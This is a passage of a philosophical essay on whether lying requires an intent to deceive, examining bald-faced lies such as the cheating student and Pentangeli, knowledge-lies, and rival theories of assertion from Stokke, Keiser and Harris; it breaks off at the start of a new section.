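# Must a liar intend to deceive? Replies to bald-faced lies and knowledge-lies

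## What does the intent-to-deceive clause require, and which cases threaten it?

On the usual understanding, to lie is to say something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Dictionaries define the word roughly this way, and until about twenty years ago almost every philosopher who wrote on lying took the definition for granted. Then several of them began to doubt its last part. They pointed to people who say false things they know nobody in the room could believe, and who seem to be lying anyway. If those people are lying, then a liar need not be trying to deceive anyone.

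Whether a liar must intend to deceive matters in ethics because moral philosophers have often explained what is wrong with lying by what is wrong with deceiving, and that explanation fails for any lie that involves no deceit. Perjury laws differ on whether they require this intent. *Don't be deceived* (Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska 2023) notes that the British statute requires only that a sworn witness wilfully made a material statement that he knew to be false or did not believe, while the Canadian code also requires an intent to mislead. The answer also affects what to call a false sentence that a language model was prompted to produce.

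### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon sets out the traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The definition has four conditions: a liar makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it true.

A lie requires a statement, made in words or some other conventional sign. A nod in answer to a question counts, and so does Morse code, but a man who fakes a limp deceives people without lying to them.

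The speaker has to believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has still lied. It also follows that misleading someone by telling the truth is not lying. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. If that is true but she went out with Valentino last night, she has misled John without lying.

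The statement must have an addressee. Suppose two men know that the FBI is tapping their telephone, and one tells the other about an invented midnight pick-up to mislead the agents. On this definition, he is not lying to the agents because he is not speaking to them. Many philosophers find that too strict.

Finally, the speaker has to intend the addressee to believe what she says. This condition, the *intent-to-deceive clause*, is the one in dispute. A girl who says she got no homework today, hoping that her listener will believe it, satisfies the clause. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home does not satisfy it if both understand the phrase as a polite way of saying that she would rather not see him.

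The clause requires the speaker to intend to deceive, but she need not succeed. The girl has lied even if her listener immediately recognizes the lie. Deceiving, however, does require success. In *Liar Liar*, Carson (2008) describes it, roughly, as intentionally causing others to have false beliefs.

How demanding the clause is depends on what the false belief must be about. Mahon imagines a crime boss, Maximilian, who secretly believes that one of his henchmen is a police informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. Maximilian wants the henchman to think that Maximilian believes this, but does not intend the henchman to believe it himself. Under the standard clause Maximilian is not lying, so some defenders of the clause have widened it to include an intention to mislead the hearer about the speaker's beliefs. Others accept an intention to produce any false belief,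 and Jennifer Lackey accepts an intention to conceal information. Widening the clause makes it easier to find deceit in cases that seemed to involve none. But a wider clause also rules out less, so a defence that depends on widening it may preserve little more than its wording.

### Why anyone wants the clause

Saying what you believe to be false is not enough for lying, since actors do it without lying. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, add the sarcastic speaker who says "Nice job, genius" to someone who has just made a mess of things. A definition of lying must exclude these speakers, and the intent-to-deceive clause does so because the sarcastic speaker does not want to convince the other person that he did a nice job. Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, counts this among the main theoretical reasons for having the clause.

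Even with the intent-to-deceive clause, the traditional definition of lying is too broad. Suppose a con man in a cheap bar tells his mark, in a joking tone, that of course he is a billionaire and that is why he drinks there, hoping the mark will take him for a real billionaire in disguise. The traditional definition makes this a lie, though many would call it a deceptive joke. Marsili has a similar complaint about someone who says "I conjecture that the blood on the blade is Reza's", knowing that it isn't. She may well intend to mislead, but she has only conjectured, and it seems odd to accuse her of lying. These examples don't threaten the claim at issue here, which is that nobody lies *without* intending to deceive.

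Anyone who drops the clause has to replace it, and the usual replacement is *assertion*, the speech act of putting something forward as true. Actors and sarcastic speakers do not put their words forward as true, so they do not lie. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what you don't believe. Thomas Carson instead requires that the liar "warrant" the truth of what he says, meaning that he promises or guarantees it, openly or by implication.

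Assertion may not be a neutral substitute, though. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, traces the problem to 1976, when John Morris replaced "statement" in the traditional definition with "assertion". From the late 1970s on, philosophers including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued that asserting something already involves aiming to get people to believe you because they trust you. If so, adding or dropping a separate clause about deceiving makes no difference to the definition. Philosophers still disagree about whether assertion requires an intention to affect anyone's beliefs, and several defences of the clause depend on the answer.

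The other attraction of the clause is moral. According to Stokke (2016), in *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests*, if every liar intends to deceive, then lying is wrong whenever deceiving is wrong, and its wrongness needs no further explanation. Lackey calls the separation of lying from deception "an unhappy divorce" for this reason, and Fallis (2015) disputes the phrase.

Opponents of the clause have answers to this. Sorensen thinks that lies without deceit are annoying and perhaps in bad taste, but morally neutral as lies. Stokke doubts that many people will accept this, and suggests that different lies are wrong for different reasons. For example, a student who escapes punishment by a barefaced denial may be doing wrong because he obstructs justice. This seems a fair reply, since we can see what is objectionable about the denial without first settling whether it deceives anyone. It does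 leave opponents with several explanations of why lying is wrong, where defenders had one. Having a single explanation is a reason to hope that the clause is true, but it isn't strong evidence for the clause.

### Three bald-faced lies

A *bald-faced lie* is a statement that looks like a lie although the speaker and the hearer both know that it is false, and each knows that the other knows. In the cases that philosophers discuss most, its falsity is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone involved knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Three examples come up often.

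Carson published the first of these cases in 2006. A student has cheated on an exam, and the dean, who knows it, calls him in. (In some retellings an invigilator caught him cheating, and in others he bragged about it all over campus.) The student knows that the dean knows. He also knows that the dean, who is afraid of lawsuits, never punishes a student who doesn't confess. So he says "I didn't cheat." Carson adds that the student may be hard-boiled enough to enjoy the dean's knowing he is guilty. For the denial to work, the student has to say the words in the right place, but he doesn't care whether the dean believes them. Stokke considers a variant in which the student fills out a form and never meets the dean, which makes it unclear whether anyone receives the lie.

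The second example comes from the film *The Godfather Part II*. Frank Pentangeli has made a deal with the authorities and is due to testify about the Mafia at a Senate hearing. At the last moment he loses his nerve and denies what he had earlier sworn to. The senators know that the denial is false, and he knows that they know. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska, who rely on this case more than any other, reduce his testimony to the sentence "The defendant is not guilty"; elsewhere the witness denies having seen a crime that a video shows him watching. Pentangeli can't hope to persuade the senators, but he can *go on record*, that is, make a statement that counts officially whether or not anyone believes it. The senators do treat it as counting, since they take it to contradict his earlier statements.

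Carson's book has another frightened witness, who is easily confused with Pentangeli. This witness gives false testimony to save his own life, and he allows that some people may believe it. In a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* quotes, Carson has him call this deception an unintended "side effect". He may therefore deceive people without aiming to, whereas Pentangeli, as philosophers tell the story, has nobody left in front of him to deceive. A reply that works for one case may not work for the other.

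Sorensen introduced the third example in 2007. Seierstad, a Western journalist in Iraq, has a local minder named Takhlef. He tells her that everything President Saddam Hussein did was good and everything he will do is good. She asks how he can be sure. He replies that he knows it from his belief in the party and in Saddam's leadership. Seierstad knows that he is lying, and Takhlef knows that she knows. His superior at the Information Ministry does not believe it either, nor does the intelligence officer who nominally works under that superior but whose real job is to watch him.

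Takhlef is probably the least clear example of lying among the three. Jennifer Saul holds that people can lie without intending to deceive, but she hesitates over statements that a totalitarian state forces its citizens to make. Because everyone has to say these things and knows they are false, she finds it at least somewhat reasonable to think that they stop being genuine lies.

*Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (Krstić 2021) uses the example of a gambler to explain why one might think that none of these speakers intends to deceive. The gambler's wife catches him holding betting tickets from that afternoon's races, and he tells her that he hasn't been gambling. He ought to realise that she already knows everything, so it is sensible to think that he is not trying to convince her. This argument assumes that nobody intends a result he takes to be impossible, a premise people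 tend to leave unstated. It also assumes that the gambler is realistic. Krstić admits that a desperate man might hope to make his wife slightly less sure, and might add that the tickets belong to a friend.

Krstić designed a different kind of bald-faced lie to get around this weakness. Artie knows that Tony committed a murder in Artie's bar, but he is afraid to testify against him. He believes that he blushes whenever he lies, and only then, and that the police know this. So he tells them that Tony definitely did not commit the crime, and counts on his blush to reveal the lie. This is a *tell-tale sign lie*, a lie exposed by a visible sign that the speaker expects or wants the hearer to read. The police don't know the truth beforehand, so there is no common knowledge. But Artie wants them to learn it, and it is hard to see what he could be trying to deceive *them* about.

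### Knowledge-lies

Sorensen added another threat to the clause in 2010. He calls an assertion that *p* a *knowledge-lie* if the speaker intends it to keep the hearer from knowing that *p* is untrue, but does not intend it to make the hearer believe *p*.

Suppose a teacher asks her class who broke the window. The culprit confesses, and then all the other pupils do too, one after another. Each wants to leave her unable to tell who did it, and none expects her to conclude that he in particular did. Without the false confessions, the teacher would have known that the boy in the third row was innocent. Now she doesn't know this, although she has not come to believe that he is guilty. The case fits the mechanism Krstić describes in *Knowledge-lies re-examined*, in which the lie works by making the hearer stop trusting everybody's testimony on the matter and is not meant as evidence for what it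 states.

The cheating student need not affect the dean's beliefs at all, but the pupils are trying to make the teacher worse informed than she would have been, so it is less clear that they are innocent of deceit. Sorensen's case that they are innocent depends on taking deception to require a false belief. But belief comes in degrees. A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If it is deceptive to raise someone's credence in a falsehood, then many knowledge-lies may be ordinary attempts to deceive.

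### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty for the traditional definition comes from three claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. The cheating student, Pentangeli, Takhlef and the tellers of knowledge-lies are lying.
2. Everyone who lies intends to deceive someone.
3. The cheating student, Pentangeli, Takhlef and the tellers of knowledge-lies do not intend to deceive anyone.

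Any two of them rule out the third. A critic of the clause does not need all the examples, since a single genuine lie told without intent to deceive would refute a claim about every lie.

*Non-deceptionists* conclude that people can lie without intending to deceive anyone. They include Carson, Sorensen, Saul, Stokke, Don Fallis and Seana Shiffrin. The position is older than the recent debate, since Aquinas thought that even a lie told in jest was a lie. Sources classify Augustine differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups him with Aquinas among those who think an untruthful statement is enough for lying, while Stokke lists him among those who require an intent to deceive.

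*Deceptionists* keep the clause, so they must say either that these speakers are not lying or that the speakers do intend to deceive.

Some people deny that the speakers are lying because they think no assertion took place. Jessica Keiser, for example, thinks Pentangeli is making a move in a courtroom game with its own rules, not in a conversation. Daniel Harris treats some bald-faced lies as *conventional acts*, speech acts that exist only through an institution's rules, as verdicts and marriage vows do. A simpler option, which Arico and Fallis describe, is to say that bald-faced lies are lies only in name, as decoy ducks are ducks only in name. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska demand that deceptionists who take any of these views explain why the statements strike so many people as lies, and the demand seems reasonable.

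The other way to keep the clause is to argue that these speakers do intend to deceive. The deceit might have a different content from the one people first look for, as it does when Maximilian talks to his henchman. Lackey's proposal that concealing information is enough is a defence of this kind, and so is the appeal to credences in knowledge-lies. The deceit might also have a different target. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think that Pentangeli means to deceive the court and not the people in it. On their view, the court is an *institutional hearer*, a body that counts as a listener and can itself be deceived. Or the intention itself might be unusual. A man who is obviously drunk and insists that he hasn't touched a drop may be irrationally trying to deceive people when he cannot succeed. Carson's frightened witness might have an *oblique intention* to deceive, meaning that he foresees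 that people may believe him and accepts this without aiming at it.

A deceptionist need not give the same reply to every case. Keiser thinks that many bald-faced lies are intended to deceive, and she applies the courtroom game only to those that aren't. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska use the institutional hearer for Pentangeli and the irrational attempt for the drunk. But a defence that adds a new device for each awkward example starts to look ad hoc.

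The judgements of ordinary speakers do not settle the matter either. According to the handbook chapter *Bald-Faced Lies*, people who read such stories in experiments often say both that the speaker is lying and that he is being deceptive. This seems to favour those who look for a hidden deceit, and Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska offer their account partly to explain it. But Keiser objects that whoever tells the story can stipulate that the speaker does not intend to deceive anybody about anything. If the speaker still seems to be lying, the deceptionist can no longer appeal to a hidden deceit and has to argue that he was not lying.

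## Are bald-faced lies assertions?

Once a storyteller has stipulated that a speaker does not intend to deceive anyone, deceptionists have to explain why that speaker isn't lying. Several of them say that he isn't lying because he hasn't asserted anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody lies without asserting something.
2. Nobody asserts something without intending to give the hearer a reason to believe it.
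3. A bald-faced liar does not intend to give the hearer a reason to believe what he says.
4. So a bald-faced liar asserts nothing, and he does not really lie.

Krstić (2025), in *On the connection between lying, asserting, and intending to cause beliefs*, attributes this kind of argument to Chisholm and Feehan, Jörg Meibauer, Marta Dynel, Keiser and Harris, among others, before rejecting it. Deceptionists who argue this way need not find a hidden victim or a secret aim. They can agree with their opponents about everything the cheating student and Pentangeli want, and disagree only about what kind of speech act the two perform.

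### What does asserting require?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chisholm and Feehan (1977) hold that a man asserts *p* to a woman if he states *p* to her in conditions which, he believes, justify her in believing both that he accepts *p* and that he intends to help cause her to believe that he accepts it. The cheating student knows that the dean knows he cheated, so he can hardly think that the dean would be justified in taking him to be sincere. By this definition, then, he states that he didn't cheat but doesn't assert it.

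This definition concerns what the hearer may believe about the speaker, not about *p*. The crime boss Maximilian's remark to his henchman is therefore an assertion, although he means to mislead the man only about what he himself believes.

In *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, Harris (2020) defends a more demanding definition of assertion, from the philosopher Paul Grice. On this view, people communicate by revealing their intentions to change each other's minds. To assert *p* is to intend the hearer to believe *p*, partly because she recognises that intention. The hearer has understood the assertion if she recognises what the speaker wants her to believe, even if she doesn't believe it.

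Keiser's 2016 definition is weaker. As Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska explain it, the speaker only has to intend her words to give the hearer a reason to believe that she believes them. Suppose a bookkeeper with a reputation for fibbing tells an auditor that the accounts are complete. She expects him to stay undecided, but she intends her words to give him some reason to think she believes them. On Keiser's definition, she has made an assertion. On Harris's, it is doubtful that she has, because she doesn't intend the auditor to end up believing her.

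The definition of assertion affects how much of the intent-to-deceive clause the argument can save. If asserting means intending the hearer to believe what you say, every liar intends exactly what the standard clause requires. On Keiser's definition, a liar need only intend to give her hearer a misleading reason. Keiser counts this as deceiving because it intentionally worsens the hearer's epistemic position, but the liar need not intend the hearer to believe the lie. Her definition is easier to accept, but it supports a weaker clause.

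### Pentangeli in the courtroom game

Keiser applies the argument only to bald-faced lies told without an intention to deceive, and her main example is Pentangeli. She classifies other bald-faced lies as ordinary assertions, though Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska point out that she gives no specific examples of them.

Philosophers of language distinguish a *locutionary act*, which is uttering words with a certain meaning, from an *illocutionary act*, which is what someone does in uttering them, such as asserting, asking or promising. According to Keiser, Pentangeli performs only a locutionary act. He gets his audience to attend to the proposition that he never knew any Godfather, but he does not intend their recognition of his intention to lead them to do anything with it. She therefore calls his testimony a move in a courtroom game, which she thinks began as real conversation and became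 so structured and conventional that it turned into something separate.

Her exam example is perhaps more persuasive. A pupil who writes that Paris is the capital of France is giving an answer to earn a mark. He isn't telling the examiner about France, since he knows that she already knows this.

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska reply that Pentangeli wants much more than to have people attend to a proposition. He wants the court to take his words at face value and record them for future use. This is true, but the court will record his words because its rules require it to, and it would do so even if nobody had any idea what he intended. Keiser denies that he relies on people recognising his intention, and the objection doesn't show that he does.

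### Refusals, insults and rituals

Harris also divides up the cases, treating some bald-faced lies as irrational attempts to deceive and the rest as either *indirect speech acts* or conventional acts, neither of which he counts as assertions.

Harris's example of an indirect speech act is about a couple who have divided the chores. Bob is supposed to mow the lawn at two o'clock. At five past two he is still playing a video game, and Ann asks him what time it is. "Oh, it's about 1:45," he says. It is obvious to both of them that it's after two. Harris thinks Bob is indirectly telling Ann that he isn't going to start mowing yet, and perhaps also rubbing in that she can't make him.

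Harris models this on Grice's account of irony. Someone who says "X is a fine friend" about a man who has just betrayed him only *makes as if to say* it. He does not mean it, and relies on the obvious falsehood to make the listener look for another message. By contrast, when a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the passer-by means what he literally says and also hints that the garage is open. Harris thinks Bob, like the ironic speaker, means only the hint.

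In a less playful example from Meibauer, a husband who has obviously spent the night with another woman tells his wife, "I slept in my office last night." Harris suggests that the husband is letting her know that he won't apologise, won't discuss it, and doesn't think she can hold him to account. Meibauer thinks he is openly refusing to cooperate in the conversation and thereby insulting her. Harris finds Meibauer's reading plausible for some bald-faced lies, but thinks the story has too little detail to decide between the two readings.

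Harris illustrates conventional acts with his own wedding. He married in Nova Scotia, where his vow had to include certain words in a certain order, and he had to say it at the right point in the ceremony, before someone with the legal power to officiate. Sincere talk would not have married him without these conditions. He thinks legal testimony works the same way. A witness could stand on the courthouse steps and tell the judge, the jury and the lawyers everything he knew, then go inside and say it all again. He would tell them nothing new the second time, but it would still matter because only then would his words enter the court record.

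Harris extends this to the cheating student, who says "the magic words" that prevent a punishment. One might object that the dean's policy is informal, whereas the rules for a Senate hearing are explicit. Harris answers that rules can bind people without anyone writing them down, as some of the law does in a common-law system. The student only needs to know that the dean follows the policy.

It is less clear that these categories help defend the intent-to-deceive clause. Harris is defending Grice's account of assertion, so he only has to show that Pentangeli isn't asserting anything. He allows that Pentangeli's testimony is a lie in ordinary usage, and gives other reasons for not trusting ordinary usage. But if Pentangeli can lie without asserting anything, then lying does not require asserting, and the argument fails at its first step. Krstić lists Harris among the argument's supporters,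 while Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska read him as rejecting the traditional definition altogether. A deceptionist who borrows Harris's account of testimony has to add that false testimony of this kind is not lying.

### Scripts and political performances

Ishani Maitra compares bald-faced lies with acting. Perhaps Takhlef is like an actor when he praises Saddam Hussein, since the regime has in effect written his lines. In an abstract from Doc'In Nicod, a doctoral seminar in Paris, the speaker makes a related proposal about Pentangeli. All statements, factual or fictional, first enter a temporary "workspace", and bald-faced lies are more like fictional statements than like typical lies, on this proposal.

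Teresa Marques, who thinks that bald-faced lies are assertions, objects to the comparison with actors. We accuse the student and Pentangeli of lying, but nobody accuses an actor of lying for speaking his lines. If the student and Pentangeli were only performing, we should treat them as we treat actors. Marques thinks a bald-faced liar is trying to get everyone to treat his statement as an assertion in good standing, even if they don't believe it. This describes Pentangeli better than the comparison with actors does. Unlike an actor's denial on stage, Pentangeli's has real consequences for him and for the man he refuses to accuse.

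Melkonian-Altshuler offers another theory in *Political Bald-Faced Lies are Performative Utterances*, comparing a politician's obvious falsehoods with saying "I do" at a wedding, where speaking the words helps to bring something about. A president who says there is no war in Ukraine, knowing that there is one, is trying to make the falsehood *pass for truth*, which means that groups of people behave as if it were true. He needs a public platform and political power to do this, and he speaks mainly to people who already share his interests. One of her examples is Donald Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, which some of his supporters acted on by storming the Capitol.

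Her theory does little to support deceptionism. She classifies these statements as lies and agrees with the non-deceptionists that bald-faced lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. She also uses "bald-faced" in a different sense. Following Michael Lynch, she counts a statement as a bald-faced lie if the speaker believes it false and there is obvious, overwhelming evidence against it. A crowd can ignore obvious evidence and believe what it hears, so a politician may well hope to deceive part of his audience. The student and the dean, by contrast, have common knowledge of the truth. The theory also doesn't extend easily to Takhlef, who has no great political power and is talking to one journalist.

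### Does the student add anything to the conversation?

Non-deceptionists need an account of assertion under which the student does assert that he didn't cheat. Stokke takes his from Robert Stalnaker, who explains conversation in terms of *common ground*. A proposition belongs to the common ground if everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, and everyone believes that everyone accepts it. People accept a proposition in this sense when they treat it as true for the time being, whether or not they believe it. For example, Alice and Bob may both know that a man at a party has sparkling water in his martini glass, but still refer to him as "the man drinking a martini" because it's a convenient way to pick him out.

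For Stokke, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. The student wants to go on record as not having cheated, which Stokke takes to mean that he wants this to be common ground. So the student asserts that he did not cheat, and since he believes this is false, he lies. Blečić (2020), in *Bending and Stretching the Definition of Lying*, notes that Stokke also denies that anyone can lie with a conversational hint. On Stokke's view, then, whether Bob lies to Ann depends on what he says about the time, not on what he hints about the lawn.

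Harris objects that the dean could reply, "That's false and you and I both know it," and add that he won't punish the student, who will just have to live with his guilt. The denial would then never enter the common ground, and neither of them could go on talking as if the student were innocent. Yet the student would have got what he wanted. Harris concludes that Stokke has confused two ways of accepting a claim. The student wants the dean to treat the denial as true for official disciplinary purposes, and doesn't care whether the dean treats it as true in the conversation.

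This seems right about what the student wants, but it does not show that he has asserted nothing. A councillor may propose a motion that she knows the council will reject, so that the minutes show she proposed it. She has still proposed it, and she gets what she wants even though the motion fails. In the same way, the student may propose that the dean accept his innocence, and benefit from having done so even though the proposal fails. Harris refutes Stokke's explanation of going on record as wanting something to be common ground, but asserting can still be defined as *proposing* something for the common ground.

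### Lies, metaphors and jokes

Keiser objects to Stokke's account on different grounds. A man who tells his lover "You are the cream in my coffee" knowingly says something literally false and deceives nobody, but he isn't lying. Anyone who drops the intent-to-deceive clause therefore has to explain why the student asserts what he literally says and the man does not. Keiser first raised this objection in 2016 and develops it in detail in *The Limits of Acceptance* (2020).

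Keiser first grants Stokke that most people find it counterintuitive to deny that the student lied, and that a theory of lying should match ordinary judgement where it can. On the face of it, Stokke's theory classifies bald-faced lies, metaphors and jokes correctly, whereas a Gricean theory gets bald-faced lies wrong. But Stokke's results depend on the idea of accepting something "for the purposes of the conversation", which she thinks he never makes precise enough to test.

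Stokke's most concrete test is whether people can repeat or presuppose a claim without causing surprise. The literal content of the coffee metaphor seems to fail it. If Mona has said the line to Jack, a bystander would cause confusion by remarking that Jack doesn't realise Mona thinks he's a dairy product. But Keiser observes that the bystander could naturally say that it will be bad news for Jack if Mona becomes lactose intolerant. People treat the metaphor as if it were literally true because this helps them to communicate something else, just as Alice and Bob do with the martini. Stokke answers that such remarks presuppose only the metaphor's figurative meaning. Keiser replies that this is circular, because Stalnaker defines presupposing a claim as accepting that it is common ground.

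The test also has trouble with a case from Fallis. An informant in a parking garage falsely tells a journalist that the Attorney-General was behind a cover-up. He warns her that he will say it only once and will deny it if she repeats it. His statement is clearly a lie, but he refuses to let anyone build on it. Stokke answers that the informant does add the claim to the common ground and merely pretends that he hasn't. Keiser objects that, if so, we can no longer find out what is in the common ground by watching how people talk.

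Jokes raise a similar problem. At the 2018 White House Correspondents' Dinner, the comedian Michelle Wolf said that Trump was so broke he looked for foreign oil in his son's hair. Someone could have called out "Did he find anything?", accepting the claim for the sake of the joke. Stokke says that jokes and plays use an unofficial common ground, while assertions go into the official one. Keiser asks how to tell the two apart. Official information need not last longer, because the dean and the student may drop the pretence of innocence as soon as the meeting ends. Stokke also suggests that a joker can take her words back without trouble, whereas the student could still be accused of lying. But this uses our judgements about who is lying to identify the official common ground, which Stokke introduced to explain those judgements.

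These difficulties are serious for Stokke, but they do not show that bald-faced lies aren't assertions, and non-deceptionists have other accounts available. In his doctoral thesis, Marsili (2017) defines lying as insincere assertion and denies that it requires an intention to deceive. Patrick Leland had argued in 2015 that bald-faced lies are assertions by appealing to the speaker's rational responsibility for them. If asserting something means committing oneself to it, then metaphors are much less of a problem. Mona doesn't have to prove that Jack is a dairy product, whereas Pentangeli does have to answer a senator who asks how his denial fits with his affidavit.

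Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska also turn Keiser's charge against her. Suppose someone in the witness box says sarcastically that Jack is a fine friend, and everyone there recognizes the sarcasm. What he says is false and is a move in the courtroom game, and he doesn't intend to give anyone a reason to think he believes it. He therefore meets all of Keiser's conditions for a bald-faced lie of Pentangeli's kind, but intuitively he hasn't told one. Keiser could say that the court would record his sarcasm as sarcasm. That seems right, but it means the court distinguishes what a witness puts forward as true from what he doesn't, and it is hard to see what that distinction is if no witness in Pentangeli's position asserts anything.

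### Perjury, contradiction and "That's false"

There is also a legal objection to the view that Pentangeli asserted nothing. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska cite legal writers who take "statement" in the British perjury statute to mean an assertion. One of them, Lawrence Solan, describes the American federal statute in the same terms. If Pentangeli made no assertion, it isn't obvious that a court could convict him of perjury.

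This objection is weaker than it looks. A legislature can forbid false testimony under oath whatever philosophers call it, and the lawyers who write "assertion" in their commentaries probably don't have Grice's theory in mind. Harris accepts that the word can have different technical uses. Mathematicians, for example, call lines of a proof assertions. He could say that people commit perjury, like bigamy, by performing a conventional act.

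Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska do better when they compare testimony with the conventional acts it supposedly resembles. A jury that finds a man guilty makes him guilty in law, but a witness who says he is guilty doesn't change his legal status by herself. The lawyers can challenge her, other witnesses can confirm or contradict her, and the court wants to hear from her because of what she knows. Pentangeli is likewise challenged at his hearing. When Senator Kane tells him that he is contradicting his own sworn statement, he replies that the FBI promised him a deal, so he made up a lot of things about Michael Corleone. People do not usually answer a challenge to a marriage vow by offering evidence for it. Pentangeli may give his explanation only for the record, and his tone in the film makes it obvious that he isn't testifying in good faith, but he is still behaving like someone who has to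 defend a claim.

Testimony can also be more than one kind of speech act at once. Someone in a stuffy room may say "It's very hot here" to get another person to open the window, and Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think she makes the request by asserting that it is hot. Similarly, Pentangeli could assert something while performing an act that only a witness can perform. They also think that the witness in Harris's courthouse steps example performs the same kind of speech act outside and inside, but to a different audience. Harris's example shows that testifying adds something to assertion, but leaves open whether testifying also replaces assertion.

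They have a separate test for the indirect speech acts. Ann could answer Bob by saying "You know that's not true. It's already past 2 pm." This reply is natural because Bob has said what the time is. If someone sarcastically calls Jack a fine friend, a listener who protests that this isn't true, because Jack is a terrible friend, has missed the point. So Bob, unlike an ironic speaker, doesn't seem to be making as if to say something. They add that the dean in Harris's own example says "That's false" to the student.

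The test counts more against the comparison with irony than against Keiser's idea of a separate game. An examiner can write "That's false" beside an answer even if the pupil was only trying to get a mark, and people say the same to a wild guess. The fact that "That's false" is a natural reply to Bob and the student shows that they used their words literally. A deceptionist can accept that and still deny that they asserted what they said.

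It is hard to say where Keiser's separate games stop. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska note that buying things, asking for directions and asking after someone's health all follow scripts. If a script is enough to turn a conversation into a game, there may be very few genuine conversations left. A vague boundary isn't fatal, since many useful distinctions have one, but Keiser needs a way to recognise a game without already knowing whether the speaker intends to deceive. Otherwise she can reclassify any counterexample as a game, and the claim that every liar intends to deceive can't be tested. She can recognise a Senate hearing by its procedures and records, which exist whatever the witness intends. She has much less to point to when Takhlef talks to a journalist.

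### Must someone who asserts want to affect belief?

Krstić rejects the argument's premise that asserting requires an intention to give the hearer a reason to believe. If he is right, the student can assert that he didn't cheat without caring at all what the dean believes.

The case of a truthful speaker can support the view that bald-faced lies are assertions. Suppose a second student did not cheat, but his dean is certain that he did. He knows that nothing he says will persuade her, and he says "I didn't cheat" only because of her policy on confessions. It would be odd to say that he has asserted nothing, since he seems to have told her the truth. But the guilty student uses the same words for the same purpose. If the innocent student makes an assertion, it's hard to see why the guilty one does not.

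Keiser could reply that the innocent student probably still hopes to give the dean some small reason to believe him. A real student probably would, but we can stipulate that this one has no such hope. Keiser herself insists on this kind of stipulation when deceptionists look for hidden deceit in the bald-faced lies.

Krstić's 2021 paper on tell-tale signs challenges the same claim with a variant of Artie's story. Pinocchio, whose nose grows when he lies, tells the police that the murderer Tony definitely isn't in his house, expecting his nose to reveal that Tony is there. He is not trying to give them a reason to think he believes what he says. No court or dean's office supplies rules that turn his words into evidence, so the appeal to a separate game doesn't seem to apply.

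Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think that statements like this resemble irony, because the speaker believes the message he wants to get across. On their view he may only be making as if to say that Tony isn't there. But Pinocchio's plan works only if his nose grows, and it grows only if he lies. If making as if to say something is not lying, his nose shouldn't grow and the police should learn nothing. A deceptionist could answer that the nose reacts to saying what one believes false, whether or not this is lying. The story doesn't rule this out, though most people who know it would say that the nose detects lies.

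Harris would probably not worry about examples like the innocent student, where Grice's definition gives an odd result. He treats assertion as "a theoretical posit", and for him the definition is justified if it belongs to a good theory of how people communicate. He is not trying to describe how people ordinarily use the word "assert", which hardly occurs outside philosophy.

This defence is reasonable for a theory of communication, but it creates a problem for the argument about lying, which has to use "assert" in the same sense throughout. Philosophers accept that lying requires asserting mainly because actors and sarcastic speakers don't lie, and requiring a liar to put her words forward as true is enough to exclude them. If "assert" means putting something forward as true, the student and Pentangeli appear to assert. If it means revealing an intention to change the hearer's beliefs, it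 is no longer obvious that every liar asserts, and non-deceptionists have no reason to grant it. Deceptionists therefore need a reason other than the case of actors and sarcastic speakers to think that lying requires assertion in Grice's sense.

### Which cases can the reply handle?

The reply is most plausible where an institution gives the words an effect that has nothing to do with belief. Pentangeli's testimony is the best example, although his contradictions and explanations count against treating it as pure ritual. The cheating student is the next best, and the variant in which he denies cheating on a form may suit deceptionists better than the original. If the university only needs him to tick a box, he may be doing little more than choosing the option that ends the procedure. It is harder to believe that he tells the dean nothing when he looks her in the eye and says "I didn't cheat".

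Bob and the unfaithful husband are in ordinary conversations, so a deceptionist has to appeal to irony or insult instead. This works reasonably well for Bob if he and Ann both take his answer as a cheeky refusal, but then it's not very clear that he was lying. The husband is a harder case because he may insult his wife *by* lying to her, just as the person in the stuffy room makes a request by asserting something. Showing that he insulted her therefore doesn't show that he asserted nothing.

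Takhlef could be reciting the regime's lines, and Saul's hesitation to call such statements lies gives this reading some support. But when Seierstad asks Takhlef how he can be sure, he gives her a reason, which makes him look more like he is defending a claim than reciting.

The reply does not cover the gambler whose wife has found his betting tickets, or the drunk who insists that he hasn't touched a drop. Neither man is playing a special game or hinting at something else, so deceptionists have to say that both are trying to deceive. The reply also doesn't help with knowledge-lies. The pupils who confess to breaking the window need their teacher to take each confession seriously as a claim about who did it. If she could dismiss the confessions as a performance, they would not stop her from knowing who was innocent.

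## Does the bald-faced liar deceive the hearer about something else?

If the cheating student does assert that he didn't cheat, a deceptionist who wants to call him a liar has to find something he means to deceive someone about. The obvious person is the dean. She knows he cheated, so he can't hope to fool her about that, but people who say false things often want to mislead their hearers about other matters. A guest who tells his host that the soup is delicious may care less about her opinion of the soup than about her opinion of him. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that the bald-faced liar means to deceive the hearer about something other than what he asserts.

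### What the speaker herself believes

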